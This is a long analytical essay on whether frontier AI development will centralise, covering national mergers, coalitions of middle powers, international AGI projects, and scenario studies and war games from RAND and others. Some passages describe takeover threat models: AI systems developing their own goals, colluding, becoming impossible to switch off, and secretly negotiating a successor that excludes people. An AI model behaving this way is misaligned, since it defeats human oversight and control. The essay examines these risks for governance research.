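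A government might also be able to end competition between several projects by passing a law to merge them. But forcing companies to merge would be slow and conspicuous, whereas officials could quickly grant one project a secret exemption.

Giving the companies copies of the model weights, instead of access through the project's servers, would make the arrangement harder to reverse. A government that cancelled it could stop further transfers, but the companies could keep and build on the copies they had. Each copy would also be another target for thieves. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a similar arrangement for a dominant project that still has rivals. The project would have to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as extra computing power. If training runs used 3.3 times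 as much computing power each year, and better methods tripled what each unit could achieve each year, such a model would be about a year old.

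## What makes dispersed development centralise

AI projects can merge within one country, within an alliance or across the whole world, and international dispersion affects each kind of merger differently. A strong foreign rival gives a government its best argument for merging its country's AI companies. Countries that can't keep up alone have a reason to build a joint project. But a single global project becomes harder to arrange when more governments would have to give up their own.

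### Mergers within a country

Most American proposals for a state-led project have been about winning a race. In November 2024, a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In November 2025, President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for scientific research. His executive order compared the programme's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

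None of this has produced anything like the original Manhattan Project, which was publicly funded and run by the military. Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, from the White House in January 2025, but private investors were to pay for it. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) contrasts this with the Apollo programme, where the federal government was both underwriter and customer. At Stargate's main site in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI and Oracle abandoned an expansion of nearly a gigawatt after OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed. A government that regarded the site as a weapons programme would probably have paid for the expansion anyway.

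AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of compute to the Genesis Mission, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is about 0.3% of what Goldman Sachs expected large American technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure and related goods in 2026. The US government's strongest intervention came in June 2026, when it restricted access to the newest models but left Anthropic and OpenAI as separate companies.

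Some people want the state to take over AI development for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals. Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it to oligarchs. But a government could nationalise several companies and keep them separate, so public ownership doesn't have to mean a single project.

A merger in one country can also prompt a merger in another. Suppose that, as IFP estimates, American projects have 16 times as much training compute as Chinese ones, and that four equal projects share each country's compute. The table shows the ratio of the largest American project's compute to the largest Chinese project's.

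| | Chinese projects stay separate | Chinese projects merge |
|---|---|---|
| American projects stay separate | 16 | 4 |
| American projects merge | 64 | 16 |

Each government improves its position by merging its projects, whatever the other does. If both merge, the ratio returns to 16, and neither country has any domestic competition left. China would also gain from merging first, so American restraint might not prevent a Chinese merger. The table assumes that a merged project uses its compute as effectively as four separate ones would, and a government that doubted this would have less reason to merge.

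An openly announced merger might provoke sabotage as well as imitation. Common Dreams cites a 2025 study in which Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang warned that if a state openly sought a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would respond with sabotage, including attacks on data centres. A rival could easily mistake a merger meant to improve safety for an attempt at such a monopoly.

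This pressure to merge applies mainly to the United States and China, because few other countries have several serious projects to combine. France can choose whether to support Mistral, but merging it with other French projects would add little.

### Is a single project inevitable?

Some supporters of a single Western AI project say one will happen anyway, so governments should start designing a good one now. Davidson and Hadshar agree that starting early would be better if a single project were certain, but they don't think it is. They reply to three arguments that it is inevitable.

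#### Economies of scale

Training a model costs the same however many people go on to use it, so a project with more customers can spread the cost more thinly. As training gets more expensive, fewer projects can afford it. If the whole market brings in revenue $R$ and each project costs $C$, the largest number of projects that can cover their costs is

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{R}{C} \right\rfloor ,$$

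where the brackets mean rounding down. A market worth $600 billion and a project cost of $150 billion leave room for four projects. If the market grows to $700 billion but the cost rises to $400 billion, there is room for only one, because two would earn $350 billion each and lose money. A growing market can therefore support fewer projects if costs grow faster.

Davidson and Hadshar argue that a second project has a reason to enter as long as revenue is more than double the cost. They expect economies of scale to reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. How many remain depends on how competition affects prices. If four rivals cut their prices so much that the $600 billion market shrank to $450 billion, only three could survive.

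One project might still be the most efficient option, since it would spend $150 billion where four would spend $600 billion in total. Davidson and Hadshar reply that markets don't always reach the most efficient outcome, and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the duplicated spending. They add that antitrust law makes monopolies difficult. The law should restrain companies, but a government that wanted a merger could change it or grant an exemption. The AI industry has already asked for an antitrust exemption on safety grounds, a request Townhall calls dubious.

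Already, only a few companies can afford to compete. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026) counted five that had been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model costs, and judged that three of them were getting little for their money. Leicht points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was renting out its compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The market looks like it could shrink to two or three leading companies, but this isn't evidence that the last two would merge.

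State subsidies can sustain projects that the market would not. In the example with a $700 billion market, two projects would each be $50 billion short. If both were in the United States, one would probably close or buy the other. If one were American and the other Chinese, each government might be willing to pay $50 billion to avoid depending on its rival. A third project would be much more expensive to sustain, because each of the three would then be $167 billion short.

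Governments may also close their markets to foreign AI. Suppose the $600 billion market splits into an American bloc of $400 billion, a Chinese bloc of $150 billion and the rest of the world at $50 billion. At $150 billion per project, the American bloc can support two projects, the Chinese bloc one and the rest of the world none. The split reduces the total from four to three and leaves China with a single project, but it also protects that project from American competitors. So rivalry between countries can make centralisation more likely within each country but less likely worldwide.

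#### A decisive advantage

The second argument is that once a project automates its own research, it may improve so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage. Other projects might survive, but power would in effect be centralised in the leader. Davidson and Hadshar are very concerned about this but think governments could prevent it. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, and the law could require it to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell the weights of somewhat weaker models to its competitors. They think such measures could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well.

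All of these measures need a government with authority over the leading developer. Congress could order OpenAI to share its weights with Anthropic, but it would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to share them with a Chinese developer, and it couldn't order a leading Chinese developer to share anything. The reply is therefore more convincing for a race between American companies than for one between countries. A country that fell behind would have to rely on theft, its own deterrent or withholding supplies that the leading country needed.

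#### Government involvement

A government that regards AGI as vital to national security will want some control over it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, just fired from OpenAI, predicted that AI would set off a national security effort on a scale not seen in half a century (The Free Press, *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*). Davidson and Hadshar accept that governments will be heavily involved, but point out that they can also work through defence contracts and public-private partnerships.

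So far, events support them, since the American government has become much more involved in AI without merging any companies. But a government might behave differently if it thought AGI was months away. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company were about to build the first AGI, its government would take over, and that the resulting project would be rushed and exclude other countries. That prediction assumes very rapid improvement after AGI. If progress were slower, a government would have more time to try contracts and regulation first.

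### Pooling among allies

Middle powers have a different reason to merge their efforts. Members of a joint project pay for training once between them, and all of them can use the resulting model. If ten countries split the cost of the $150 billion project in the earlier example equally, each would pay $15 billion for a model that would have cost it $150 billion alone.

Pooling is one of several options. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a country could specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with a superpower or combine systems from several suppliers. A RUSI commentary on WiredGov recommends that middle powers leave AGI to the superpowers and compete to put ordinary AI to use. Pooling makes most sense for a government that thinks it will need the best models and doesn't trust anyone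 else to supply them.

#### A club that shares research and compute

ECFR proposes that the European Union start a "club" with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would do joint research, share computing centres and help poorer countries adopt AI. The EU would open its planned gigafactories to other members, who would contribute money and share their own machines in return.

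The research would focus on alternatives to the American approach, such as AI that understands and acts in the physical world. ECFR hopes that a breakthrough would reduce the cost of catching up. France and Germany took a small step in this direction in November 2025 with a Frontier AI Initiative, which is backed by 30 leading researchers and aims to attract public and private money.

ECFR accepts that even a cheaper method would need to be scaled up, so the club would have to buy a lot of compute anyway. The planned European facilities would hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, enough by the earlier calculation for about three simultaneous training runs of $10^{26}$ operations. That could support serious research, but it would be a small base from which to overtake companies that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

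#### Leicht's "Moonshot"

Leicht assumes there is no cheap way to catch up. He thinks middle powers that decide they need their own frontier AI should copy the method known to work and pay whatever it costs. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, reports that Leicht estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

Five American companies planned to spend more than these sums in 2026 alone. Brookings puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year at over $700 billion, and says no coalition of middle powers could match them dollar for dollar. It also doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion each will change much. Mistral's latest funding round, reported as $3.5 billion in The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026), would cover about 0.7% of Leicht's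 budget.

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the likely founding members. Britain, Japan and South Korea would bring valuable skills and supply chains, but he doubts they would reliably join, given their security ties to the United States. The United States could also persuade members to leave one at a time, for example by offering Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls. If a member that paid a fifth of the cost left, the others would each have to pay 25% more, which would give them a stronger reason to leave too.

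To prevent this, Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they can't easily withdraw. That would make the coalition more stable but harder to join, since a government would have to give up control before it had seen any results.

Leicht regards the project as a last resort. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends that countries build weaker models of their own and buy access to the best ones from several suppliers. Replying to the Moonshot essay in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises its honesty about costs but worries that it could become an excuse to do nothing. A smaller project that never reached the frontier could still be useful if it made a cut-off less damaging, though it would be much less useful in the scenario Leicht fears most, in which only the best systems count.

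#### Coordination without a joint model

Chatham House's October 2026 commentary is more cautious. It urges Britain to drive cooperation among middle powers and take a leading role on AI security, and it welcomes Canada's call for coalitions to build and govern AI, but it sets out no budget or plan for a joint frontier model. Britain's prime minister has promised to lead work on a global agreement and to put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

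The cooperation governments have agreed to so far is closer to this than to a moonshot. Britain and Canada renewed a partnership in October 2026 under which they will work on common security standards, share information about emerging risks and explore joint testing, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

| Proposal | Cost | Members | Main obstacle |
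|---|---|---|---|
| ECFR's club | €20 billion for the EU's gigafactories, plus other members' contributions | EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea | It needs a cheaper route to the frontier |
| Leicht's Moonshot | About $500 billion over four years | EU, Canada and Australia at first | American pressure could break it up |
| Chatham House's coordination | No joint training budget | Britain and other middle powers | Members would still depend on foreign frontier models |

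#### CERN and Airbus

Supporters of joint projects often cite two European precedents, CERN and Airbus. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, governments share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* proposes a "CERN for AI" with enough compute to train frontier models, which its members would govern jointly. It would also do safety research and work with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) cites both precedents as evidence that such cooperation is feasible, and urges these "bridge powers" to act before they become more dependent on the United States and China.

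Airbus is the better model for a project that has to sell something. European governments pooled money and talent to build an aircraft manufacturer that could compete with Boeing. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI" that would coordinate energy, compute, data and talent. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* argues that middle powers face barriers of scale at every stage of AI development. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a smaller group of India, France and Japan, with a shared reserve of computing power. It warns that members will be tempted to make separate deals, as countries did over American tariffs.

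Neither precedent involved technology that changes as fast as AI. A particle accelerator or an airliner remains useful for decades, so a project that finished three years late could still succeed, whereas a frontier model that arrived three years late would be far behind. CERN also publishes its results, which an AI project might not want to do with a dangerous model. The precedents do show that governments can share an expensive project for a long time when each gets something it couldn't afford alone.

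#### Why allies might not pool

The United States may make a competing offer. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to deal with AI risks. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Carney had earlier called for middle powers to work together against pressure from great powers. A country that expects good access through Washington has less reason to pay for an alternative.

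National ambitions are another obstacle to pooling. Chatham House (2026) expects defence spending and worries about dependence to push more countries to develop their own AI, and thinks this could eventually produce a multipolar but fragmented landscape. A government that has spent heavily on a national company will be reluctant to fold it into a joint project based elsewhere. Middle powers are therefore most likely to pool their efforts while none can reach the frontier alone, and less likely to if several get close.

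If a pooled project did reach the frontier, it would centralise development within the alliance but spread it more widely across the world. Its members would be safer from a cut-off, but the United States and China would have a third competitor in the race.

### One project for the whole world

Some researchers want governments to build AGI in a single international project. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, so that nobody had to race, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He develops the idea in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* and considers its details a best guess.

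#### The Intelsat model

MacAskill's preferred precedent is Intelsat, an international organisation that countries founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly commercially rather than for war or pure science. Intelsat also shows that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value.

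Under the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, a small group of democracies would found an AGI project, with votes based on each country's ownership share. The United States would own 52% and run the project day to day. Forethought argues that limiting other members' influence this way would make the plan more acceptable to the US government and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control over its computers and model weights.

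With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. Its partners would have real power only over decisions that needed a larger majority. If a decision needed two-thirds, the United States would have to win over partners with about 15% of all votes, nearly a third of the partners' share. So the project's protection against an American dictatorship would depend mostly on which decisions needed the larger majority, and on whether the partners physically held anything the United States couldn't do without.

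Satellites were also a less frightening technology than superintelligence. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but a Chinese AGI project outside an international project would restore the race that the international monopoly was meant to end.

#### If the project became a world government

*AGI and World Government* considers what would follow if the first AGI project gained a decisive strategic advantage. By default, the project's board would decide whom its AGI obeyed. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own. Whoever governed the project would then effectively govern the world, unless they chose to give power back.

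Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become too powerful for outsiders to resist, because its own government could take control of it first. Other countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or cutting off chip-making equipment. They would find it harder to restrain an international project that included the whole chip supply chain and most of the strongest states. An international project is therefore less likely to fall under one ruler, but more likely to become that powerful.

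Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project should belong to several governments, rather than to a single government or to companies. It also suggests that the project's first rules should expire after a fixed number of years, because members could design better permanent ones later with help from advanced AI.

Each country should have a fixed number of votes, with more for larger countries. If each person had one vote, a country might gain control by rapidly creating digital citizens. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. The drawback of fixed votes is that if two countries began with equal populations and votes, and one grew tenfold, each of its citizens would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other.

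The most controversial conclusion is that only democracies should govern the project. Forethought argues that the United States would probably refuse to give up enough power for global democratic control, and that insisting on it might lead to a purely American project. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

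It adds that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a few hundred million to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. This is a reasonable argument about how many moral views the project would represent, but a much weaker one about protection, because the people left out would have no vote on decisions that could ruin their lives.

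Forethought wants countries outside a multinational AGI project to receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will never violate their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. But a project powerful enough to rule the world could also break its promises. Outsiders would have more reason to trust its promises if no single member could use the AGI alone, or if outsiders kept some means of retaliation.

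#### More projects to give up

A worldwide project needs the consent of every country that could otherwise build AGI. Each will compare its share of the joint project with what it expects to get from racing. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner of a race and nothing to the losers, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. If a careful joint project has a 5% risk of catastrophe, the countries in it have an expected value of 95 to share.

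Countries may be overconfident. Suppose two equal countries each overestimate their chance of winning by ten percentage points, and so put it at 60%. If the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, each demands $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 48$ to join a deal. Together they want 96, slightly more than there is to share. The third column of the table shows how dangerous everyone must think the race is before a deal becomes possible.

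| Countries with projects | Each one's estimate of its chance of winning | Race risk needed for a deal | Race risk if each project has a 5% risk | Race risk if each project has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 21% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 30% | 37% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 20% | 53% | 40% | 65% |

Adding countries makes it harder to satisfy every country's demands, but it also makes the race more dangerous. If each project carries an independent 5% risk, groups of two, five and ten countries all fail to agree on a worldwide project. At 10%, the groups of five and ten can agree, while the group of two narrowly fails. Dispersion can therefore obstruct a worldwide project when people think each AI project is fairly safe, and make one possible when they think each is riskier.

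The example probably understates how hard it is for a large group to merge, because it assumes that every country joins or none does. In a group of ten, each country may hope that the other nine will merge and make the world safer while it goes on alone. In another respect the example may overstate the difficulty, because a ten-point error doubles a country's estimate in a group of ten but raises it by only a fifth in a pair. If everyone overestimated by the same proportion, the number of countries wouldn't affect their total demands.

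Fear of a race can grow quickly after a disaster. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI predicted that the two presidents would negotiate after an AI accident that killed many people. They consider a formal treaty unrealistic because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and say that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown doesn't exist yet. They have in mind an agreement to slow down, which would require much less of a government than handing its best AI project to an international board.

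Smaller agreements might make a joint project easier later. Forethought has proposed a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress, partly because it could make an international project more likely. But *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), discussing Britain's plans for the G20, argues that even common safety rules need the United States and China. Britain can organise the talks, but it has no comparably important frontier project to offer in exchange for an American or Chinese one.

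## Dispersed and concentrated scenarios compared

An arrangement that reduces racing can still leave most people with no say over AI, and one that shares power widely can be very hard to restrain. The table compares five arrangements, with each entry giving the most likely effect and then a condition that would reverse it. In the second and third rows, no other country has a project near the frontier.

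| Arrangement | Racing | Power between countries | Power within host countries | Further centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One world project | Ends, unless a country stays out or builds its own AI in secret | Members share it, unless one member holds most of the votes or hardware | No government controls the AI alone, unless the project escapes its members' control | Already complete, unless members leave and restart national projects |
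| One project in one country | Weak, unless rivals can copy the model and catch up | The host dominates, unless AI is slow to turn into power or others control vital supplies | Highly concentrated, unless courts and legislators can enforce limits on the project | Already complete at the frontier, unless other countries pool their efforts and catch up |
| Several firms in one country | Strong between firms, unless one law binds them all | The host dominates, unless the firms publish models close to their best | More widely shared, unless one firm pulls far ahead or the government directs them all | Training costs push firms to merge, unless revenue grows faster than costs |
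| One project in each of two rival countries | Strong, unless each fears a shared catastrophe and trusts the other to hold back | Balanced between the two, unless one gains a decisive lead | Highly concentrated in both, unless each has strong independent checks | A merger is unlikely, unless an accident frightens both governments |
| Projects in many countries | Hard to restrain, unless the others can punish a country that speeds up | Widely shared, unless progress is so fast that a small lead becomes decisive | Concentrated where a country has only one project, unless citizens can use foreign models | A world project is hard to agree on, unless every country thinks the race is very dangerous |

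Today's arrangement combines the third and fourth rows, because the United States and China each have several firms at or near the frontier.

People in different places may rank the rows differently. For a German company that buys American AI, one American project and several American firms carry the same important risk, that the US government can cut off its access. For an American voter they are very different, because more people can expose or resist an abuse of power when there are several firms.

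Some of the conditions depend on how fast AI improves. A government has time to correct a bad arrangement if progress is slow, but if it is very fast, one country could come to dominate before anyone has decided to centralise development, even if many countries had projects at the start.

Root's model and RAND's two-country game both support the condition that would reduce racing between two rivals. The entries on power within countries have weaker support because nobody has yet observed an AI-enabled coup.

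### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) describes eight scenarios for a world transformed by AGI. It arranges them by how centralised development is, with either several actors racing closely or one actor in the lead, and by who gains power as a result.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
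|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The two scenarios in which the United States gains differ mainly in whether AI favours attack or defence. In the Coalition of Democracies, developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. Defences keep up with attacks, so the military balance doesn't change suddenly and the United States can let the technology spread among its allies. The United States and its allies restrict access to chips and data, which stops China and Russia from making full use of their own breakthroughs. Pavel and colleagues accept that this scenario depends on a technical lead bringing a geopolitical advantage, and that a country following closely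 behind might do just as well.

In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of development. Foreign projects are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. The United States also depends far less on other countries than it does in the first story. Neither condition holds at present, since IFP estimates a 6.5-month lead and the American industry relies on Taiwanese factories. The comparison suggests that centralisation can be a response to dangerous technology as well as a cause of concentrated power.

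The Wild Frontier and the AGI Coup describe two ways for every government to lose power. In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, chips are easy to get, and thieves or developers spread the models' weights. Companies, states and criminal groups all use AGI for their own ends, and the least careful of them train superintelligence. Governments struggle to deal with so many threats at once.

In the AGI Coup, a few rich companies rush to automate AI research, and armies come to rely on their systems. The systems develop goals of their own, coordinate with one another and become too essential to switch off. For a takeover to happen this way, human oversight must fail, and the systems must collude and be strong enough together to overcome governments. Pavel and colleagues don't try to explain how the systems would overcome governments, so the scenario shows what a takeover would depend on but not how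 likely it is.

The AGI Coup is in the "one actor" row even though several companies race in it, because the single actor is a coalition of AI systems. In the New '90s, the single actor is a country with many AI companies. RAND's centralisation axis therefore combines the number of countries, the number of projects and the number of independent AI systems, which can vary separately.

The outcome axis also has no column for a world in which both superpowers gain at everyone else's expense, the outcome middle powers have most reason to fear. In Cold War 2, the United States and China reach rough parity, and RAND counts this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its advantage.

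The remaining scenarios focus more on how governments respond to AGI than on who builds it. In Authoritarian Advantage, surveillance and central control help China absorb the disruption from AGI, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. In the Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty that both superpowers secretly evade. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China is frightened by a growing American lead and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

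Pavel and colleagues reviewed existing research, drafted scenarios and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. They filled every cell of the grid, so the good and bad outcomes in both rows are not evidence that the rows are equally dangerous. They call centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development, but this is a judgement based on interviews and reading. They also acknowledge that the two axes influence each other.

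The lists of assumptions are the most useful part. A government hoping for the New '90s, for example, could check each year whether foreign projects were falling further behind and whether the country was becoming less dependent on imported chips.

### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

In *Advanced AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arrange five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated development of the most advanced systems is. They warn that neither dimension is precisely defined and that the placement is approximate. The web version, *The future of AI*, describes the extremes of the concentration axis as a single dominant actor and several competing ones. Each scenario has two endings.

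| Scenario | How it begins | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, and smaller, cheaper models spread | People adapt to useful but limited AI | Hackers misuse a powerful open-weight model |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | Europe develops a competitive alternative | The companies use Europe's dependence against it |
| Diplomacy | A rogue AI incident leads governments to cooperate | A treaty licenses advanced AI | Trust fails, and military development continues |
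| Arms race | The United States and China each pool their companies' efforts | War over Taiwan | A fragile balance between rival blocs |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research in both countries | People prosper but lose much of their control | AI systems take over |

The paired endings help separate the effect of dispersion from that of other factors. In Plateau, development is fairly decentralised in both endings. One ending turns out well because a huge training run disappoints and society has time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a similar model, and outsiders remove its safeguards. Wide access helps in the first case and is dangerous in the second because the models differ in what they can do.

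The Arms race scenario resembles the fourth row of the comparison table. The United States secretly brings its three leading AI companies together, and China responds by merging its companies into a consortium and stealing American model weights. The two countries then attack each other's power supplies. China eventually proposes a pause on military AI, but the United States refuses because it can't verify one. These events fit the incentives in the earlier merger example, but Özcan and colleagues invented them, so they aren't evidence that governments would behave this way.

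Dated scenarios have an advantage over RAND's because readers can compare them with events. In Plateau, private funding for large training facilities dries up by late 2026. Instead, large American technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars that year. Progress could still slow later, but not because of the lack of investment that the scenario describes.

### What people do in simulated races

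Scenario writers decide what every government and company does. In a simulation game, players make some of those decisions, so they may find moves that a single group of writers would miss.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Players represent the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all of which want to build radically transformative AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and averaged about four and a half hours. An independent interviewer then questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

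Players usually formed blocs along national lines. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

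Good outcomes almost always depended on competitors coordinating. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them, and even then players often deceived each other. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and made the situation less stable.

The experience also made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see such agreements between democratic and non-democratic governments as critical, though difficult to write.

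These findings are weak evidence about real governments. Players know that nobody will die if they order an attack, and they have an afternoon to make decisions that would normally take years. The game's designers chose the rules and the pace of progress, and they wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The account of the 43 sessions also relies on three people's memories. Every game starts with several competitors, so the games can't show whether a world with one project would have done better. The repeated thefts and broken agreements are still useful warnings about what people try when the rules let them.

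RAND's Two Moonshots exercise looks more closely at decisions inside one government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Participants advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, they learn that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has passed a threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

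Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or obstructing China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage more seriously considered actions that could destabilise relations with China, and favoured bypassing the government's normal procedures.

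Participants also had to judge claims about AI that they couldn't easily check. In the second turn, the company that said it had built AGI was also asking for help. A government without its own experts might enter a race because it believed a company's self-interested claims.

The exercise fits the theoretical models, in which racing depends on what governments believe about the rewards of winning and the dangers of AI. But participants made decisions only for the American side, so the six runs can't show how China would respond. The exercise's premise is also uncertain. CNAS judged in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. The imagined programme would cost nearly twice what Goldman Sachs expected large Chinese technology companies to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

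### Are many powerful AI systems safer than one?

Besides the number of competing countries and companies, the number of independent AI systems also matters if those systems become powerful enough to act against their developers. Some researchers call this the polarity problem. A single project can run a million copies of one model, but copies with the same flaw provide little protection against each other.

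The case for having many systems is that they can keep each other in check. If one of five equally strong systems has the wrong goals, the other four might contain it, whereas nobody would be left to stop a single superintelligence that dominates the world and has the wrong goals.

Suppose each system has an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The chance of a takeover then depends on what a takeover requires.

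| Equally strong systems | One misaligned system is enough | Misaligned systems must be the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |

Having more systems reduces the risk if defence is strong enough for a majority to contain the rest, but greatly increases it if any one system can cause a catastrophe alone. As with competing projects, adding more systems leaves the risk unchanged if they all share the same flaw. The benefit also disappears if each system is more likely than not to be misaligned. If each has an independent 60% chance of being misaligned, the chance of a misaligned majority rises from 60% with one system to 68% with five.

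The table counts misaligned systems as allies, but they might have incompatible goals and obstruct each other. That would protect people only until the systems reached a deal. In the loss-of-control ending of the Centre for Future Generations' Take-off scenario, American and Chinese AI systems have conflicting goals and fear mutual destruction. They negotiate in secret and build a joint successor that pursues a weighted compromise between their goals, and people have no part in the agreement. Pavel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models might collude, but accept that their AGI Coup scenario assumes collusion on a much larger scale than anyone has demonstrated.

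Several systems could also fight each other. Suppose two of them are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of whatever they are competing for. Each can expect $0.5 \times 0.8$, or 40% of the total, by fighting now. Suppose also that the first system expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% by next year. Its rival could then expect 64% from fighting and would accept no less in a deal, which would leave the first system at most 36%. Because that is less than 40%, the first system does better by attacking now, unless its rival can make a binding promise to give it more than 40%. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 40%, it could still get up to 52% peacefully next year, so a deal would be possible without a binding promise.

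Rapid progress makes large shifts in strength more likely, and so makes this kind of war more likely. More systems also mean more relationships that can break down. But three weaker systems might combine to deter a strong one, and AI systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to make promises that governments can't.

The case for plurality depends on AI systems cooperating well enough to contain a dangerous one and avoid war, but not so well that they combine against people. Human overseers would somehow have to encourage the first kind of cooperation and detect the second. Many of RAND's interviewees thought that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern, and that if there were many, untrustworthy people would be more likely to control one.

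Plurality would be useful even without a risk of takeover, because a well-behaved single system would still have to serve somebody's idea of a good future. Forethought argues that concentrated power makes it less likely that humanity will reflect together and explore many kinds of future. Several systems controlled by different groups would leave more room for disagreement, provided the groups could coexist peacefully.

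### Davidson and Hadshar's verdict

Davidson and Hadshar weigh most of these considerations in Forethought's note on whether there should be one Western AGI project. Their best guess is that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and say nobody should be sure that merging would be good.

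They expect merging to bring little benefit to offset that harm. Governments could instead regulate racing between Western companies, which might also compete to look responsible. Because they expect a merger to intensify the race with China, they doubt it would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover or improve America's chances of building AGI first.

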